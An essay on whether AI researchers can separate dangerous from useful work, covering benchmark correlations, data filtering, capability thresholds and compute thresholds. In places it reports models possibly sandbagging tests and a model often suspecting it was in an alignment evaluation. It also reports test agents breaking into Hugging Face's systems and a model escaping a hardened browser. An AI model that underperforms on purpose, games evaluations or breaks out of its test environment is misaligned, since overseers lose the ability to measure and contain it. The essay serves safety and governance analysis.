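Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, gave the best-known demonstration of a shared skill in 2022. They had a model that invents molecules and other models that score them. Normally a molecule gains points if it looks likely to act on the target of a drug, and loses points if it looks toxic:

score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity

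For a conference on threats from new technology, researchers changed their drug-discovery software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. These included VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked, and anyone who wanted to use one as a poison would still have to synthesize it.

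Chemists have to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, so nobody could have built the useful model without the dangerous skill. The people involved still know whether they are building a toxicity predictor or reversing the sign of its score to search for poisons. A ban on either activity would be easy to understand, but both bans have drawbacks. A ban on reversing the sign would be easy to break in secret, and a ban on predicting toxicity would make medicines more dangerous.

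### The common factor in benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test with scored answers, tend to do well on others. This is some evidence that the same research produces both useful and dangerous capabilities.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If the eight tests were unrelated, each sum would capture roughly an eighth of the variation. The first sum captured nearly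 80%, and the first three together captured about 97%.

The first sum was close to an average of all eight scores, so one can read it as general capability. Within a family of models it rose steadily with the size of the training run:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

Here S is general capability, C is the number of training FLOP, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to S. The group could also predict how well GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would do as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a formula they had fitted to models weaker than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

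In the engineer's case, this is strong evidence that useful and dangerous capabilities depend on the same research. Cheaper computation makes a larger C affordable. A larger C raises S, and nearly every score rises with S, so he can't speed up only the harmless part of the run.

Later work found a weaker version of the same pattern in newer models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component captured about half of the variance. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places every model and benchmark on one numerical scale.

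Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released many years apart. Any model from 2025 will beat any model from 2019 at almost everything, which almost guarantees high correlations. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor and another found three.

A more serious problem is that scores can rise together without depending on a shared ability. Large hospitals tend to be better than small ones at both heart surgery and maternity care because they have money for both, but training the midwives doesn't improve the surgery. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) makes the related point that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between a person's abilities, not simply the number of abilities the person has.

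Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible worlds in which AI models would get much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can't improve one skill without improving the others. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of the skills and developers fund work on all of them. Researchers in a contingent world could quite easily define the work to refuse as teaching models to hack or to design viruses.

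The second component in the data separated models that were good at agent tasks, but worse at images and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models at one end were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the split seems to reflect developers' choices rather than a necessary trade-off between skills. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI's author called it weak evidence. Developers also spend heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which suggests that skills don't all improve together automatically.

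How hard it is to separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones may well depend on the stage of training. Pretraining on more text with more computation seems to improve almost every skill, while post-training on chosen tasks improves some skills more than others. If so, an engineer working on pretraining has little way to improve useful skills without also improving dangerous ones, but someone who builds practice tasks for post-training can do so at least some of the time.

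### Is safety research separate?

The alignment researcher might hope that her work is different in kind. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested something close to this. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score, using the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured about 71% of the variance. They then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each of a set of safety benchmarks, where a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the results were:

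| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
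| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |

A company could improve its scores in the first four rows just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

The last two rows show that some safety properties do not improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues treat these correlations as low, because nobody could pass off a bigger model as an improvement on either property. But the −66.8% correlation is substantial. The more capable models flattered their users more, so anyone who reduced the flattery was working against the trend.

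They also found that researchers could not reliably tell in advance which benchmarks would be separate from capability. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy. Another had a correlation of 20.1%, although the two seem to test the same thing. To find out whether her goal is distinct from capability, an alignment researcher therefore has to measure it rather than reason from definitions.

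The study compares finished models, so, like the work on common factors, it can't show that a particular safety method raised capability. Showing that would require looking at the method's history.

### Training from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down, and they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

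In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Human raters preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-weight version trained this way to replies from the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained similarly, came out that November and soon reached a mass market.

Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay. He argued that it was the simplest plausible approach to alignment and that people had to try it before they could work on the harder problems it leaves open. He thought it had sped up AI only slightly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models usable. He also thought that keeping models clumsy would have hidden their abilities and made later progress more abrupt. Critics answered that ChatGPT had brought in enormous investment and started a race between companies, and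 that safety researchers should not have contributed to this.

The two sides were arguing about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could observe. Neither side denied that the same method had made models both more obedient and easier to sell. The two effects are related because customers also want models to do what they intend.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be partly defended if "capability" is used in the strict sense, which excludes how easy a model is to use. A patient expert could already get a good deal out of GPT-3, and much of the training brought out abilities the model had gained in pretraining. On this view, Christiano and his colleagues mainly increased the demand for capability. That may not reassure someone who wants to avoid speeding up dangerous AI.

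### Removing hazardous knowledge

By removing text from the training data, several groups have now produced models that lack particular knowledge but keep their other abilities. A model's abilities therefore do not all have to rise together.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats. They found these documents using a list of telltale terms. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the non-profit that took part. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier kept some of the harmless documents from being dropped during the final stage of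 pretraining.

The unfiltered model could answer half of the questions on a standard test of threat-related biology, although nobody had deliberately taught it the subject. That score overstates what it had learned, since always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. On a stricter version, in which the model has to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading were close to the unfiltered model's. The group then trained the filtered models on the missing biology for 10,000 more steps, using about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), but they still fell short of the unfiltered one.

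Other experiments point the same way, with varying force:

- At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance. Performance elsewhere showed no significant drop, but more aggressive filters began to damage ordinary chemistry and biology.
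- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They cut individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and its answers to medical exam questions were close to guesses. It lost a little biology and nothing measurable in other subjects.
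- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data of models much like the protein scientist's. The largest model got worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and stayed as good as before on all others.

Filters that flag hazardous training documents are imprecise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when O'Brien's group set its classifier to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They propose steering what the model learns from hazardous material into a reserved set of weights during training, then setting those weights to zero. This method is less affected by mislabelled documents than filtering is, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about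 6%.

Anyone with the weights and suitable data can also easily undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost skill in their largest model for at most about $80 of computing time. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed a subject during pretraining, which meant that relearning it took more than 20 times as much training text. O'Brien (2026) wrote that his own paper had been too optimistic, and that companies should not rely on filtering alone to make openly released models safe.

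Filtered knowledge can be put back through further training. That is a problem for anyone who plans to publish a model's weights, but it is only a weak objection to drawing a line that researchers refuse to cross. Someone restoring the knowledge has to collect viral sequences or weapons papers and train a model on them, and would almost certainly notice doing so. Filtering means that a model no longer picks up this knowledge by accident, so someone has to add it deliberately, and a researcher could recognize and refuse that work.

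### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training documents works for scientific knowledge because only a small share of them contain the precise facts. A model trained without any mention of a certain bird flu mutation is unlikely to describe it correctly. But the researchers don't expect filtering to remove tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

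General skills are especially hard to remove by filtering training data. A model learns to reason from proofs, court judgments, repair manuals and arguments about football, so no set of documents teaches reasoning and nothing else. A developer could make a model bad at hacking by deleting all computer code from its training data, but the model would also be bad at programming, and few customers would want it.

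General skill can also make up for some of the missing facts. A commenter on O'Brien's post objected that a model which knows physics and chemistry might work out how to build a bomb without reading instructions, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. Models can also learn from very little relevant text, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training text. Rathi and Radford concede that their filter looks for text related to a subject and may miss text that builds the ability less obviously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

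In the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, larger models trained on unfiltered data were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without any proteins labelled as viral still made about 36% of that gain from smallest to largest, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%, presumably because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as others. The effect of filtering varied greatly between viruses, from large for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, to close to zero for the family that includes influenza. So even in a field where hazardous data are labelled, part of the dangerous skill comes from general improvement.

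### Agents and the tools around them

Coding agents are the hardest case. To make an agent, developers put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it open files, run commands, keep notes and try again when something fails. An agent that repairs a security flaw typically works through these steps:

1. It reads the code and guesses where the flaw is.
2. It writes an input that should trigger the flaw.
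3. It runs the program on that input and reads what happens.
4. It revises its guess until the flaw shows itself.
5. It changes the code and checks that the same input no longer does any harm.

An attacker also needs the first four steps and does something different only after them. The scaffold contains nothing specific to security. With better note-keeping, the same agent might book travel or reconcile accounts more reliably, so the person who improves it has even fewer signs that the work could be dangerous than the chemist who built a toxicity predictor. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability drove performance on agent tasks in general, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mythos 5 achieved top scores in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have trained it for both, so the scores alone don't prove that one skill led to the other.

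The skills needed for hacking and for ordinary programming do not overlap completely. Another commenter on O'Brien's post argued that models can locate and patch a flaw more easily than they can build a working attack, which may require chaining several weaknesses together with little feedback. Most programmers never need to build attacks. The builder of practice tasks could therefore decline to write exercises that reward an agent only for breaking into a system, and she would know when a manager asked for one. Defenders would lose something, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw matters. A model might also still learn much of the skill from thousands of ordinary repairs. O'Brien wants to know whether developers can filter out knowledge of hacking while keeping knowledge of ordinary software engineering. He expects this to be difficult, but he had also expected difficulty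 with filtering out biology knowledge.

Agents also make it less effective to filter dangerous facts out of training data. O'Brien's group found that its filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may not need to have memorized much. In 2025 the group gave this little weight because a person with a search engine could find the same passage without help. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind. He can code, but agents that run his experiments day and night still help him enormously. If agents can give the same help to someone working from a dangerous paper, their ability to carry out long tasks matters more than what the model has memorized.

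### How much of the premise survives

Dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones when someone speeds up training code or improves a general scaffold, because the work has no separate dangerous part for them to see.

This is roughly true of the alignment researcher. She can measure how much more useful her method makes the model, but she can't tell which dangerous abilities will become easier to use as a result. It is only partly true of the person who builds practice tasks. She would notice a request for exercises in breaking into servers, but most of her work is writing exercises in repairing ordinary software, which wouldn't stand out.

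Protein scientists can mostly separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones, because their data are labeled to show which proteins belong to viruses that infect people. Leaving those proteins out would do little harm to the search for enzymes and many drugs, though it would hinder vaccine design. Evaluators can also tell the two apart, because they always know which dangerous ability they are trying to draw out.

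The sceptic's "mostly" is therefore fair. Researchers can recognize work that gives a model hazardous facts or trains it on a narrowly harmful task, and a norm could cover that work today. But they can't pick out the dangerous share of general progress in reasoning, coding and long tasks, and more of the danger is likely to come from that progress as agents get better at finding and using information for themselves.

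## Lines drawn at what a model can do

Even if researchers can't tell which of their work is dangerous, someone can test the resulting model. A researcher could then stop once the model can do something dangerous enough, regardless of how it was built. AI companies already have policies based on this idea that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt.

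### The parts of a threshold

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through an example about weapons of mass destruction. Applied to biology, it has five parts:

1. A threat scenario. Someone with no specialist knowledge wants to make and release a biological weapon.
2. The ability that the scenario requires. The model would have to stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and working out what had gone wrong.
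3. A test for that ability.
4. A level. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give the amateur "a substantial chance" of success.
5. A required response. The developer may release the model only where a determined user would fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model.

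The test is the hardest part. Testers want to know the model's uplift, which is the difference it makes to an attacker's chances:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

The direct way to measure uplift would be to have one group of amateurs try to make a weapon with the model's help and another group try without it, then compare how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. In the most realistic tests, amateurs work in a laboratory on a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. In others, a human expert answers the amateurs' questions by chat, which shows where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common tests are sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

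A model that does badly on a question set is probably nowhere near the threshold, because answering questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through laboratory work, but a model that does well may be past the threshold or still far from it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one, the model would have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He thought developers should assume that a model that passed might well have the dangerous ability, because they would have no practical way left to find out.

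### The words that need judgment

The table compares the first biological threshold in three companies' frameworks. Anthropic's wording comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. Google DeepMind's comes from its first framework (2024), which it has since revised.

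| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "A non-expert" |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly enabling" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | "Other means" |
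| To do what | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop known biological threats that could cause "severe harm" |

All three depend on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful", with no number attached. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The increase sounds significant when described as a tripling, but not when described as a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

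Whether a model crosses a line also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's original 2023 policy measured the added risk against what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. A fixed date deals with the puzzle of the heap because small increases add up across successive models. If a company compared each model only with the one before, every step could look insignificant however far the series had gone.

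Anthropic also has a higher threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define most of these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and "a small number" means something like hundreds. The weapon would be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the AI models of 2023. The footnotes leave less room for argument about what the threshold means, but it is even harder to test than the lower one because nobody can hire such a team to design a pandemic and see whether it succeeds.

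The thresholds are at least specific to the harm. They concern help with mass killing, so a model that only gets better at writing or accounting does not cross them.

### Attempts to agree on common levels

A threshold in one company's policy is of little use to researchers at another. Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie primer, hoped that companies and governments would adopt general "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. People who disagree about the danger could accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away would expect it to require little beyond the tests.

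Karnofsky used the word "tripwires" for capabilities that trigger a response. He looked for ones that might emerge fairly soon, would require difficult safeguards, and carried either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He listed six, including advising a non-expert on a weapon of mass destruction and greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws. He offered the list as a sketch to provoke discussion.

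At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by raising them.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that AI developers pause together when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one company's model. That company would pause training and release of the model and similar ones, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear about the result and do the same. They would all resume only after someone had analysed the danger and they had put adequate precautions in place. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law could hold developers to the scheme, though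 an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust rules.

In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Alaga and Schuett don't settle what "sufficiently" means, which models count as similar, or which research is related. They are also unsure whether developers should stop doing the related research or only stop publishing it, which a researcher who wanted to join the pause would need to know.

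The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss what those limits might be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records their discussion. Biological and chemical weapons looked like the most promising subject because treaties already ban them. Several participants wanted courts to extend those treaties to AI rather than have governments negotiate new ones.

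The red line participants discussed would forbid AI systems from giving responses that can help malicious actors develop such weapons. Taken literally, that covers a good deal of ordinary microbiology. It also concerns what a system tells its users, so a company could comply by adding a filter to a model that has the dangerous ability. A researcher couldn't use this red line to decide which models to help build. For AI systems that escape human control, participants suggested thresholds that would trigger a slowdown or a halt, but these were "yet to be defined". Participants did not all agree on the specific red lines, and many feared that the lines would be purely symbolic without a technical way to verify compliance.

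### What the tests can show

Until recently the vague wording did little harm, because models did so badly on easy tests that they fell short of the thresholds on almost any reading. That is no longer true in biology. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. So it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, a situation the company called a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

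Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran into both problems. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

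This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but success was too rare for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate. Hong's group also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI help lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Companies had newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

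By autumn 2026, Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and the question was whether a model had crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

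A test can also miss a model's ability if the testers do not try hard enough to bring it out. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging" and lists among the risks it is studying. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute was testing the model's conduct, not its knowledge of biology, and a model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform on purpose. But it could, which would make a low score harder to trust.

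Hacking is much easier to test than biology, because a tester can let a model attack a real program on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one such test a new model, Astra, broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

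OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. People can argue about "many" and "hardened", but whether an attack worked is easier to settle. A researcher who wants a capability line she can apply herself would do better to start with hacking than with biology.

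### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Even when everyone agrees that a model has crossed a threshold, what happens next depends on what the developer has promised to do at that threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

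On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The main changes were:

- Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.
- It separated the safeguards it would maintain whatever its competitors did from recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. Protecting model weights from theft by hostile states became one of these recommendations.
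- It stopped listing required safeguards for several levels ahead, and recommended instead that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe enough.
- It split the chemical and biological threshold into novel and non-novel weapons, removed radiological and nuclear weapons, added sabotage by AI systems, and redefined the threshold for automated AI research.
- It promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and a report on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

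It kept the safeguards that it already had in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to support a good case for action by other companies and governments. Politicians had become more interested in competition and economic growth than in AI safety. And the safeguards needed at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" in a report. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

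The old commitment was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause, which by the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked losing the pause, but on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

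They also report Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a general problem with capability lines. When the people who measure the model also stand to lose from stopping, a stricter promise gives them more reason to measure leniently. An employer can keep calling the result inconclusive without having to relabel the project.

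Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, including a rewrite of the novel-weapons threshold in May. In 2024 it had already changed the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing instead of stricter safeguards. The company may have been right each time, but a researcher who joined in 2023 because it had promised to stop at certain levels would have seen some of those levels move and the promise disappear within three years.

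### Who decides, and when

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. Other employees do not make these decisions, but at least 200 of them receive the full risk report, most of the rest see a lightly redacted version, and any of them can report a suspected breach anonymously.

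Much of the work is usually over by the time a test produces a result. Testers need a model to test, so the people who made its training cheaper or wrote its practice tasks have already done that work. But a company may still have training left to stop, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

Agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company responded to both events by pausing reinforcement learning, the practice stage of post-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer.

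OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August with stricter security. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would soon release the model with safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI said developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. So the threshold helped to delay some training and make it safer, but OpenAI did not treat it as a reason to stop building models like Astra. A researcher who objected to building them at all would have needed her own criterion for what work to refuse.

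### A promise made in advance

She could use the company's test but choose her own response to the result. Before a training run begins, she tells her colleagues, "I stop if the tests show X." She doesn't have to separate dangerous research from useful research, or predict what the run will produce. She also commits herself before a deadline or a bonus depends on the result. The result may come after she has already contributed to the model being tested, but companies build models in series, so she can still refuse to work on the next one.

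This is the best case for a capability line, but the promise has to define X as a particular result on a particular test. She can't take these from the policy of her employer, Anthropic, which stopped using prespecified tests in 2024 because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often. She could choose her own, such as a model breaking into an up-to-date browser without help. She could instead promise to stop when the company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, but then its officers would control when she stops, and they would have one more reason not to declare it.

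A researcher also has to decide what to do if test results are unclear. If she had promised to stop unless tests ruled out serious help with biological weapons, she would probably have had to stop by May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for some of its models. A trial by Hong's group that summer then found no significant benefit to novices. If she had promised to stop only once tests proved the danger, she might still be working several generations of models later. Either promise is defensible, but two colleagues who have both promised to stop at "dangerous" models may not realize that they mean different things until one of them stops.

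The promise also has to specify whether the researcher would stop working on the model that failed, its successors, or anything that could feed into either. Somebody has to give her the test results during training, while the work can still be stopped. If she wants to prevent the work as well as keep out of it, her colleagues have to make the same promise about the same test, and an outside tester would have to run it so that they don't all depend on their employer's account of the result.

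### Verdicts on the five researchers

An engineer who speeds up training code can't use a capability threshold to decide whether to do today's task, because nobody has tested the model his work will help train. He could promise to stop if a model crosses the threshold in testing, but the same code trains every model, so he would then have to give up most of his job.

A researcher who builds practice tasks is better placed to refuse, because companies can test a model between rounds of reinforcement learning as well as at the end. Before writing the next batch of exercises, she could ask for the results of the latest hacking tests, and decline if the model has passed the level she named. This works only if the company gives her the results.

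Evaluators can apply a capability line more easily than anyone else because they produce the test results. The line gives them no reason to refuse to test, since without their work nobody would know when to stop. But they could refuse to endorse a conclusion their tests don't support. The break-in at Hugging Face also gives them a reason to refuse to run a hacking test on a model they can't contain.

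The alignment researcher may see a crossed threshold as a reason to continue her work. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment when it moved its paused work into more secure systems, and it now wants stronger evidence of good conduct before it trains further. But her method still makes the model more useful, so she would need to decide beforehand whether she is willing to help a company resume paused work.

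The protein scientist's model falls largely outside these thresholds. It can't guide a novice through laboratory work, and it would help with only part of the process from design to release that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires. He could set himself a narrower threshold, based for example on how well the model predicts the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. He can measure that at his desk before he shares the model.

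## Lines drawn at the size or strength of a training run

A company can test a model only after building it, but it must decide how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, so that it can reserve chips, budget for electricity and choose the model's size. A researcher could therefore refuse to work on any run above a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP) without waiting for a test result. The European Union and two American states have written such numbers, called compute thresholds, into law. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting how well a model predicts text instead.

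### Counting the arithmetic

As a rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes 6 × N × D FLOP. For each token of training text, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token, or 2 FLOP per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP per weight.

Meta published both of the necessary figures for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

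6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N counts only the weights in use. The estimate is rough, but the thresholds mostly differ by a factor of ten, so an error of 20% seldom matters.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

| Training FLOP | Source of the figure | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
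| 10^22 | Draft international agreement | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | Same draft | A ban, if the run is post-training |
| 10^24 | Same draft | A ban on any new training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The developer has extra duties |
| About 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimates for GPT-4, the benchmark in a 2023 open letter | A requested pause |
| 10^26 | Laws in California and New York | The developer has extra duties |

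The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It gave no FLOP figure, and OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4. "More powerful" could refer to computation or to ability, and a model can exceed GPT-4 in one but not the other. On Epoch AI's capability index, Phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, scored 131 and the original GPT-4 scored 126, although the margins of error overlap widely. Phi-4 has 14 billion weights, and Microsoft trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4.

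The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission may change the figure without a new law, and may also designate a model that falls below it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. These laws do not forbid large runs, so a researcher who refused to work on runs above either threshold would be using it for a purpose legislators did not choose it for.

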